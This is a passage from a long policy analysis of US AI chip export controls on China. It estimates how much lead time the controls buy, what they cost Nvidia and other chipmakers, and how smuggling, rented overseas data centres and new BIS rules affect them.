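| China's other supply, in H200s | Delay with tenfold growth a year | Delay with thirtyfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.2 months | 4.9 months |
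| 3 million | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 6 million | 2.1 months | 1.4 months |

When China's supply grows from one million chips to six million, the same control buys less than a third as much time. Faster AI progress also shortens the delay, even if China's supply doesn't change. The formula doesn't include the length of the lead, but either of these changes can also shorten the lead.

China's supply of domestic AI chips is growing. Domestic chips made up 41% of its AI chip market in 2025, Chan told Congress, while Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. The 41% counts only chips Chinese companies could get, so it partly reflects Nvidia's absence. But Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, and SMIC and other manufacturers hoped to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the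 most advanced type of lithography machine, although commercial use is probably years away.

Chan argues that the controls sped this up by making self-sufficiency a priority for the Chinese government and forcing Chinese AI developers to work with Chinese chipmakers. He thinks they slow China's AI in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the longer term. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* concludes that American companies should sell China highly capable chips, though not the best, to weaken its incentive to improve its own chips.

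Anthropic replies that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls. The Institute for Progress adds that selling chips to China wouldn't slow these programmes, because Beijing can require companies to buy Chinese chips and would keep subsidising production. It also notes that China can't make enough chips to meet demand, so imports would add to domestic supply rather than replace it. The two sides disagree about what China would have done without the controls, which nobody can observe. Since Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 even when Washington allowed them, selling chips seems unlikely to end the drive for self-sufficiency, but the controls may still have brought Chinese chipmakers more money and customers.

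Chinese developers have also learned to use less compute. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the model for each fragment of text. DeepSeek and Moonshot have found ways to process long documents with less compute, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run on 4-bit numbers. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compression, more efficient fine-tuning and other ways to save compute.

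They also counted how often developers copied public language-model code to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American ones. This suggests a response to the controls but doesn't prove one, because Beijing was promoting open-source software at the same time and DeepSeek's success would have attracted developers anyway.

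Efficient methods shorten the American lead only if American companies don't use them too. Chinese developers publish many of theirs, and a method that doubles the value of every chip helps the country with more chips at least as much. Some methods also work better at larger scales. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts saves 10% on a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. In that case, a developer short of chips would gain less from its own invention than a rival with more chips.

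### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has dealt with foreign availability before. During the Cold War, it and its allies coordinated export controls on computers through a committee called CoCom, which they dissolved in 1994. After that, American rules still required licences to export computers above a certain speed, and ordinary computers kept reaching that speed.

In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study for the US government, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart argued that to do any good, a limit on the speed of exported computers had to be higher than the speed of machines that were too common to control. Machines fell into that group either because foreign companies made them or because they were small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through dealers. The limit also had to be lower than the speed that important military uses required.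 Once common machines were fast enough for those uses, no limit would serve a purpose.

In a Stanford study, Goodman and colleagues estimated that machines capable of 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second were already beyond control, and that this level would reach about 7,000 by 1997. From January 1996, the Clinton administration required licences to export machines above 7,000 to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, and above 2,000 to military buyers. Later increases took the limit to 190,000 by early 2002, a 27-fold rise for civilian buyers in six years. Congress's auditors objected in 1998 that the Stanford study had offered too little evidence that foreign buyers could get such machines.

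By the same reasoning, controlling an AI chip is worthwhile until China can get equally good chips in quantity, which it can't yet do for the H200. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than the Ascend 910C, and Huawei doesn't plan to match it until the end of 2027. BIS therefore relaxed its rule in January 2026 well before China could make comparable chips, whereas officials in the 1990s justified higher limits by pointing to machines already on the market or about to reach it. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.5 times. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, which is closer to the old approach.

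The comparison has limits. AI developers link thousands of chips together, so a rule on the quality of each chip mostly raises the price of a given amount of compute. The Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese company could use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as an American one at about 50% higher cost. On a fixed budget, that leaves the company with two-thirds as much compute, which sets it back about two months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Limits on the number of chips can set it back much further.

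The computing power a rival needs may also change over time. A weapons designer in the 1990s needed a fixed amount for a given calculation, so the export control became useless once common machines could supply it. A developer trying to keep up with frontier models needs more every year. The compute used to train them has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so a chip control can keep some of its value even after China matches today's chips. But if the worry is one particular ability, such as carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack, the problem is worse than in the 1990s, because the compute needed for that ability falls every year instead of staying fixed.

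### Why the next rule may buy more time

A developer can copy less from a leader that is only slightly ahead. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can get no closer than 15.4 months behind. A control that holds China to a tenth therefore has no effect on a developer that is already 18 months behind for other reasons, until that developer tries to get closer. In this respect, chip controls matter most against a close and capable rival. The minimum lag is shorter if methods spread or improve faster. At the slower of MIRI's rates, it is ten months.

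AI's growing role in AI research may raise the value of chips further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, largely because AI agents write it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

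progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A country with as many good researchers as its rival but a tenth of the research compute would improve its methods at 35% of the rival's speed (0.1^0.45). If AI did all the research labour, the amount of labour would depend on the number of chips available to run AI researchers. A tenth of the compute would then also mean a tenth of the labour, and the speed would fall to 10% of the rival's. China has as many talented researchers as almost any country, but that advantage would count for less as AI took over their work.

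Estimates of how far this has gone differ. According to Tadepalli, the evaluation group METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. He puts the share below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute. Either explanation suggests that export controls could slow a rival's research, since AI researchers and experiments both run on chips. However, the formula covers only the methods a country discovers for itself. A follower that can copy new methods soon after their discovery doesn't need to match the leader's research.

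*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also treats algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute. On that view, a chip shortage slows a country's AI progress through both smaller training runs and fewer algorithmic discoveries.

AI agents add to the demand for compute, because an agent may work for hours on a task that a chatbot would have answered in seconds. A country with an excellent model but few chips can run fewer agents and serve fewer customers, so it earns less to spend on its next model. The Carnegie Endowment describes the returns to compute as compounding for this reason. Even if China's best model were only three months behind, China could be much further behind in how much work its models can do.

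### Could tighter controls secure a lead of 12 to 24 months?

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they stopped chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and large-scale distillation. Its paper describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the controls have worked, and China won't match the abilities of America's newest models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has left the gaps open or relaxed its rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind but cheaper and more widely used.

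Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first version because it competes with Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek for customers. Tighter rules would deprive those companies of chips and protect Anthropic's models from copying. This interest is a reason to check the numbers, though it doesn't make the prediction wrong.

The study Anthropic cites puts the American compute advantage at about 11 to 1 after tighter controls. If both countries had equally good methods and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the lead would be 12.5 months, just inside Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of 100 to 1. If growth rose to thirtyfold a year, 11 to 1 would give only 8.5 months. The Institute for Progress's range of 21 to 1 to 49 to 1 would give 16 to 20 months at tenfold growth, but it assumes that no new chips reach China and leaves out older chips. Older American chips will still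 be running in Chinese data centres in 2028.

A lead in the upper half of Anthropic's range would therefore require something besides a hardware advantage, such as American methods that China can't copy. Anthropic expects this because it believes that more compute leads to better algorithms and that AI researchers will strengthen the effect. It also attributes much of how close China is now to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. Chan agrees that these matter, but told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so much and that American researchers recognise Chinese developers' own innovations. If he is right, closing every loophole would lengthen the lead by less than Anthropic hopes.

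### What Kaplan's figures change

In the same paper, Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI's abilities had historically come from using more compute. Seven months later, its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that in recent years algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in abilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, he wrote, but compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

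Export controls can't keep a large Chinese company from training a model with 10^26 operations if it knows how. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a training run of this size would take three months on about 32,000 H200s. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60% as well as the similar H100, so the same run would take roughly 54,000 910Cs, a fraction of Huawei's output in 2025. The run would need more chips than that because Huawei's are less reliable.

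The best models may take more. In a discussion on backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10^26.

A developer with the right methods can improve its models a lot without a much larger first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The gains can come from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, but scored 137 to o3's 149. These gains still took compute, because reinforcement learning uses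 it too.

Kaplan's first point supports the view that controls buy less time. When better methods account for most progress, a follower that learns them can match a model with far fewer chips than it took a year earlier, and a rule that limits the size of its training runs may not stop it. His second point supports the view that controls buy more time, because discovering those methods takes experiments, which require chips.

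Both can be true because export controls do little to prevent China from reproducing an ability once the method is known, but they can slow its search for methods of its own. Chip controls therefore buy more time when American companies keep their methods secret for longer.

Anthropic seems to value that secrecy highly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

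## What do export controls cost American innovation?

Export controls have cost American chip companies billions of dollars in sales but so far don't appear to have reduced research on AI chips. Other customers have bought nearly everything Nvidia could make, and Nvidia earns far more than it spends on research. Companies that couldn't replace their Chinese customers have suffered more, and Nvidia would become more vulnerable if demand for AI fell.

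Opponents of tight controls argue that lost sales eventually shorten the American lead. *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner by the co-founder of an AI business coalition, argues that companies pay for research out of global sales, so losing a large market leaves them less to spend on the next generation of chips. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, adds that the American market alone is too small to support such companies.

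The argument works only if a company's total revenue falls, not just its revenue in China, if the company then cuts its research, and if that cut sets American AI back by more than the controls set back China's.

### What Nvidia has lost

Nvidia's clearest loss came in April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion and eventually recorded one of $4.5 billion. It had designed the chip for China and had few other customers for it.

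Fortune (2025) reported that customers with Chinese billing addresses bought $2.8 billion worth of Nvidia's products in the quarter to July 2025, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier. That was 6% of Nvidia's revenue, compared with the 20–25% it once earned in China. But billing addresses are a poor guide to where chips go. Nvidia billed $10.1 billion through Singapore in the same quarter, but said American customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue it booked there.

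In the next quarter, Nvidia sold almost no data-centre chips to China, according to a November report by Fortune (2025). Washington had promised licences by then, so Beijing was partly responsible. The software company VectorShift, in its summary of Nvidia's earnings call, puts H20 sales at about $50 million and attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that the company was missing out on a market of about $50 billion a year.

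H200 sales also started slowly. In July 2026, six months after BIS relaxed its rule, a US official said deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, days after Huang resigned, the interim chief executive said Nvidia had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, but Caixin described the new management as more cautious about China.

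These losses have had little visible effect on Nvidia's research budget. Between the quarters ending in October 2025 and October 2026, Nvidia's revenue rose from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion, and its operating expenses, which include research, rose from $5.8 billion to $9.2 billion. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter, three times its operating expenses, so it could replace any research money lost in China by buying back fewer shares. Nvidia left data-centre chip sales to China out of its revenue forecasts in both August and November.

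Designing a chip costs the same however many Nvidia sells, so some research projects may be worthwhile only with Chinese customers. But even the full $50 billion a year from China would add only about 11% to Nvidia's sales at their current rate.

### What happened to other companies

Nvidia is an unusual case. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined many American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on one of its restricted lists. It compared each supplier, from three years before a listing to three years after, with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

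The suppliers did much worse. In the 20 days after a listing, their shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than market movements would predict, or $857 million per company. Across 156 companies, that is a one-time loss of about $130 billion in market value. Revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison companies. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level, and banks lent the suppliers less and charged them more.

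The suppliers also became more cautious than the law required. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50–75% more often, perhaps because they feared these customers would resell to listed ones. Over the next three years, the suppliers found no replacement customers in the United States or allied countries.

Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending. They found no significant fall in capital spending, and concluded that the controls had done little to change the companies' long-term opportunities. Their results are weak evidence about the AI boom after 2022, because the company accounts they used end that year and many of the suppliers made industrial machinery or general electronics. For the yearly results, they left out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing had not caused the supplier's worst share-price fall. This omission may exaggerate the average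 harm, although they report similar but noisier results with those cases included.

Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, measured research spending directly and found no harm. Schumacher read the earnings calls of the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares to see which ones the controls had affected, then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

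| Controls | Research spending, affected companies | Research spending, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | up about 30% | up about 30% |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | up 68% | up 27% |

After the Huawei listing, patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. Schumacher couldn't repeat that comparison for 2022, because patent offices publish applications 18 months after filing. He found no case of a manager telling investors that the controls had reduced innovation.

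The 68% doesn't mean that controls increase research. The 2022 rules covered chips and equipment for AI data centres, and the market for them took off soon afterwards. Schumacher gives this as a possible explanation, along with subsidies such as the CHIPS Act. He also included only companies that were in the index in September 2024, which leaves out any that had shrunk too much to stay in it. His results make a large fall in research unlikely, but the affected companies might have spent even more on it if they could have sold freely to China.

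ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) gives a much more alarming figure for a hypothetical case in which American companies could sell no chips at all in China. It estimates that they would lose $77 billion in sales a year. ITIF multiplied that loss by 17.7%, the share of revenue that American chip companies spent on research in 2024, to estimate that research spending would fall by about $14 billion, a quarter of the industry's total. The $77 billion covers every kind of chip, including simple ones for cars. Logic chips, the category that includes AI processors, account for $26 billion. If American companies lost only a quarter of their Chinese sales, research spending would fall by about $3 billion.

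This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that research spending stays at 17.7% of revenue. ITIF considers that conservative, because companies usually cut the share they spend on research when revenue falls. But Nvidia's operating expenses fell from 10% of revenue to 8% in a year, so its research spending doesn't follow sales that closely.

ITIF's model also suggests that Chinese companies would at first gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost business, while companies in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the European Union would gain $62 billion. ITIF expects Chinese companies to use their share to catch up over the longer term.

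The donors to these think tanks have interests on both sides. ITIF lists Nvidia and Intel, which would gain from looser controls, but also Anthropic, which wants tighter ones. CSIS lists Qualcomm and Amazon among its largest corporate donors and ASML in the next group. Qualcomm and ASML sell to China, so Schumacher's finding does not help their case. CSIS has also published the opposite view in *Collateral Damage*, which draws on the New York Fed study to argue that affected companies were not finding new buyers.

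### When every chip has another buyer

The cost of a blocked sale depends mostly on whether someone else wants the chip. In November 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said "cloud GPUs are sold out", GamesBeat reported, meaning cloud companies had no spare AI chips to rent. Nvidia could not get enough memory or factory capacity to make more.

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 (an invented price) and spends $7,500 making it, which matches its gross margin of about 75%. If the US government blocks the sale, Nvidia could lose anywhere from nothing to the full $30,000.

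| When Washington blocks the sale | Nvidia's loss per chip |
|---|---|
| Another customer will pay the same price | nothing |
| Nobody else wants the chip, and Nvidia has not made it yet | $22,500 |
| Nobody else wants the chip, and Nvidia has already made it | $30,000 |

The H20 was close to the last row in April 2025. Nvidia's newest chips have been in the first row, so Nvidia loses little when Washington bars them from China. If Nvidia must also pay a 25% charge on Chinese sales, it earns $15,000 from a Chinese customer and $22,500 from an American one. An allowed sale to China in place of an American one can then reduce Nvidia's profit, unless the Chinese customer pays more.

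The H200 is probably somewhere in between. Nvidia's worldwide Hopper sales had dropped to about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, and Chinese customers alone bought more than that a year later. Other customers mostly wanted newer chips. However, Nvidia might have used the same factory capacity and memory to make those newer chips instead, in which case the Chinese sales still took some supply from American buyers. BIS's January 2026 rule forbids this, but it is hard to prove what a factory would otherwise have made.

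Taking chips from American customers has little direct effect on the lead. Suppose American developers have 20 million H200s' worth of compute and Chinese developers have one million, and 100,000 chips go to China instead of the United States. In the simple model from earlier sections, with effective compute growing tenfold a year, the American loss shortens the lead by less than a day, while China's gain shortens it by about 15 days.

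Scarcity may not last. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, and some investors feared that customers would cut their spending. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If American orders collapsed, Nvidia would still have to pay for many of those parts, and each blocked sale to China could cost it close to the full price of the chip.

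Nvidia could keep up its research even if its revenue halved. If its margin stayed at 75%, it would still earn about $43 billion a quarter before operating expenses of $9.2 billion. Smaller chip companies have less room to absorb lost sales. They are also more like the suppliers in the New York Fed study, who lost Chinese customers and could not replace them.

### How much profit does a month of lead cost?

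The same chip prices give a rough estimate of what controls cost per month of lead. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, setting China back by a month means denying it about 21% as many chips as it gets from other sources, so each month of lead requires denying more chips as that supply grows.

| China's other supply, in H200s | Chips to deny for one month | Lost profit, no other buyers | Lost profit, buyers for 90% |
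|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 212,000 | $4.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 3 million | 635,000 | $14 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 6 million | 1.27 million | $29 billion | $2.9 billion |

A month of lead costs six times as much when China has six million chips as when it has one million. If growth rises to thirtyfold a year, both costs rise by another 55%. Smuggled chips are part of China's other supply, so better enforcement lowers the cost of each month of lead. But the cost depends even more on demand elsewhere. Denying chips to a well-supplied China when there are plenty of other buyers costs less than denying them to a poorly supplied China when demand is in a slump.

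In the simple model, gaining a month of lead through extra American spending costs about $16 billion. If the chips have no other buyers, blocking their sale to China costs less per month gained until China has the equivalent of a little over three million H200s from other sources. The two costs are not fully comparable, because extra spending also gives American customers better models, whereas blocking a sale produces nothing beyond the longer lead.

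Lost research could still undo some of the gain from export controls. If China has three million H200s of its own, denying it another three million halves the compute it would have had, so American effective compute would also have to halve to cancel the effect. If China had six million of its own, an American loss of one-third would be enough. Neither figure depends on the speed of AI progress.

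The damage from lost research would build up slowly. Suppose American chips improve by 40% a year, and a large cut in research reduces that to 30%. After three years, the chips would be 20% worse than without the cut, which would shorten the US lead by a little over a month. After five and a half years, they would be one-third worse. These growth rates are invented, and there is no sign of such a cut in Nvidia's accounts, but the example shows why an export control could add to the lead for several years and then start to reduce it.

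### Selling some chips but not the best

Huang argued for selling American chips to Chinese companies so that they would stay with American technology. He told a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A developer who has written software for Nvidia's chips must rewrite and test much of it before switching to Huawei's, so a sale today makes later sales more likely.

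Selling older chips to China works best at keeping customers with Nvidia while Chinese chips are weak and scarce, but that is also when each chip Nvidia sells adds the most to China's compute. As Chinese chips become nearly as good, selling older American ones does little harm, but customers can then switch, so the United States has to offer newer chips to keep them.

Taking a share of the revenue gives the government something in return for the lost time. A 25% charge on $2.4 billion of sales would raise about $600 million. Technopolis News reports that the chips pass through the United States so that the government can collect the charge as a tariff, possibly because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, which would move China ahead by about 12 days if it already had a million H200s' worth of computing power from other sources. At that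 rate, the government would give up about a month of lead for every $1.5 billion it collected.

If China had six million, the same sale would bring it forward by only two days, so the government would give up less time for the revenue it raised. But Chinese customers with a good alternative would not pay a price that included the charge. The government would have to reduce the charge or lose the sale, which is why the best export tax in Bai and colleagues' model is lower when a rival is more self-sufficient.

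In 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold". American companies could sell China chips no more than slightly better than those it can mass-produce, and the United States would aim to keep China's total AI computing power to about a tenth of the American total. The limit would rise as Chinese chips improved, so American companies would lose fewer sales of chips that were little better than China's own.

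The limit on total computing power has the opposite effect. Every chip China makes uses up part of its tenth, and once Chinese factories could supply the whole tenth, the limit would leave no room for American chips, however high the permitted level. Washington would then have to drop the limit or ban sales that made little difference. The limit would also gain less time if AI progress sped up, as would any fixed ratio of compute in the simple model.

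Officials would also need to know which chips China can make in large numbers. Huawei's stock of dies from TSMC has already made that hard to judge, and Chinese companies could exaggerate their output to get better American chips.

The last option is to compete for customers elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, recommends "full-stack diffusion" in *The Closing Window to Win* (2025). This means selling American chips, data centres, software and models together abroad, with help from government finance and technical standards. The foundation supports export controls but thinks they have only given the US time to win these markets before China has enough good chips to export. The Trump administration adopted a similar programme in July 2025.

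Promoting exports while chips are scarce costs the government little, but it also achieves little because Nvidia could have sold the same chips anyway. Export promotion matters more when Chinese companies have chips to spare, but by then American companies may need subsidies to match their prices. According to the Washington Examiner, Chinese cloud companies have committed about $84 billion to AI infrastructure through 2027 and often charge far less than American ones. Export promotion does not directly extend the US lead, but it could replace some of the revenue lost in China and make it harder for customers to switch to Chinese suppliers later.

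### How far did the controls cause China's response?

Figures from ITIF support Anthropic's point that China's chip programmes began before the export controls. China created national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The largest fund came after the October 2022 rules, but the second was already almost 50% larger than the first.

CSIS argued that critics of the controls wrongly assume Chinese strategy depends "solely or primarily upon U.S. actions" (summarised in Export Compliance Daily, 2024). It compared selling the chips to China with selling it nuclear submarines. American companies would earn large profits, but China would still copy the submarines as fast as it could. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 fits CSIS's view.

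The best evidence that the controls had an effect comes from Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues compared Chinese companies on BIS's lists with unlisted ones. The listed companies took on more new Chinese suppliers and kept about the same number of suppliers overall. Both groups were subject to the same national policy, so subsidies alone don't easily explain the difference. However, BIS may have listed companies that Beijing was already pushing hardest to buy Chinese products, and the new suppliers may not be as good as the old ones.

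Foreign suppliers, especially those in countries allied with the United States, also gained revenue after BIS listed their Chinese customers. ASML, for instance, sold more lithography machines to China for several years before the Dutch government restricted their export.

Some evidence suggests that the controls also led to better Chinese products. The think tank CEPA cites a study of controls from 2007 to 2019, which found that affected Chinese manufacturers produced "more high-quality innovations". Like Chan, CSIS says in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls made China's drive for self-sufficiency more urgent. The controls probably did not start that drive, but they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have preferred American products.

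China has also retaliated against American companies. In 2023 it banned the American memory maker Micron's products from critical infrastructure, and Micron later decided to stop supplying server chips to China. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Its rare earth restrictions of October 2025 were more effective, and Washington suspended a new export control to get them lifted.

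The harm from this kind of retaliation depends on how much American industry relies on Chinese metals, not on how good Chinese chips are. But as China's chip industry grows, the country needs fewer American chips and has less to lose from a dispute, so it may retaliate more readily. New mines and refineries outside China would reduce the damage, but they take years to build.

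## Why have restrictions spread from chips to cloud computing and models?

Restrictions have spread because buying a chip is only one way to use American AI technology. After Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, some of those companies bought smuggled chips and some rented chips in other countries. American developers allege that others trained models on the answers of American models. US officials responded to each workaround with a wider rule, and each rule affected more people who had nothing to do with China. Some of the newer measures may still impose a small burden relative to the lead time they preserve, but nobody has measured that lead time.

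The earliest workarounds were the easiest to close. Under the 2022 rule, manufacturers could understate how fast a chip exchanged data or let buyers change that speed later, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Officials had also underestimated how far a developer could get by linking many weaker chips. BIS changed its test for restricting chips a year later, and only a few chip companies had to adapt.

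### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is harder to stop because a chip may change hands several times after Nvidia sells it. Anthropic notes in its May 2026 paper that federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. At $30,000 per chip, the invented price from the previous section, $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000 chips. In the simple model, where effective compute grows tenfold a year, those chips would move China ahead by less than two weeks if it had a million H200s' worth of compute from other sources.

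*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research company SemiAnalysis, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China, far more than in any one case. If an H200 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power a million of them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' optimistic scenario, Huawei's entire 2026 output would provide about as much compute as those million H200s.

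Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Much of the difference arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues put the value of the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Customs data can't show what was in the boxes, and SemiAnalysis sells its more detailed figures to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the 1.5 gigawatts.

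The US government has mostly responded by making exporters check their customers. In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to its restricted list and told exporters to look harder for warning signs, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Nvidia has since gone further, reportedly telling its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro told customers there, some of whom presumably had no Chinese clients, that they couldn't deliver servers already on order.

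Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market by November 2026. Enforcement can have an effect by raising prices, even if some smugglers get through, because a buyer who pays double gets half as much compute for the same money. But higher prices also give smugglers more reason to take the risk.

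### Rented chips

Chinese companies could rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy because BIS did not consider providing computing power over a network to be an export. BIS gave this advice in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek was an early example, renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. When BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023, the think tank CNAS (2023) listed cloud computing among the issues still unresolved.

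Data centres in Southeast Asia became a main source of compute for some of China's largest AI developers. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models there on export-controlled American chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the Wall Street Journal later described huge data centres in Malaysia as a key source of Nvidia computing power for Chinese AI companies.

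Parekh argues that the US government largely chose this arrangement, and for good reasons. One is that rented chips stay where the United States has some influence. It can order a data centre in Malaysia to cut off a Chinese customer, but it can't switch off a smuggled server in Shenzhen. Closing the rental route may send some customers to smugglers instead.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS control foreigners' use of American technology over a network, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, warned cloud companies to expect more work verifying customers and documenting transactions. The Senate had not passed the bill by early December.

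BIS acted without it in November, with a rule that controls the chips in a data centre but not the rental itself. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and one that already had them must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

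The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. A company with that many chips would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so the limit is low enough to prevent frontier training. The threshold applies to each data centre, and Morrison Foerster notes that data centres linked to work as a unified whole count as one. A Chinese company might still rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centres, which would suit serving customers or running small experiments but not a single large training run. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training home and keep using data centres abroad to answer users' requests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

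The rule also covers non-Chinese companies. It requires a licence for any advanced AI chip sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. BIS threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what an online shop shows its customers, are exempt.

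The restrictions still have gaps. Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. Exporters also have to know who the final customer is, which a chain of shell companies can hide. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of existing data centres "contestable", so lawyers may dispute the status of chips already installed.

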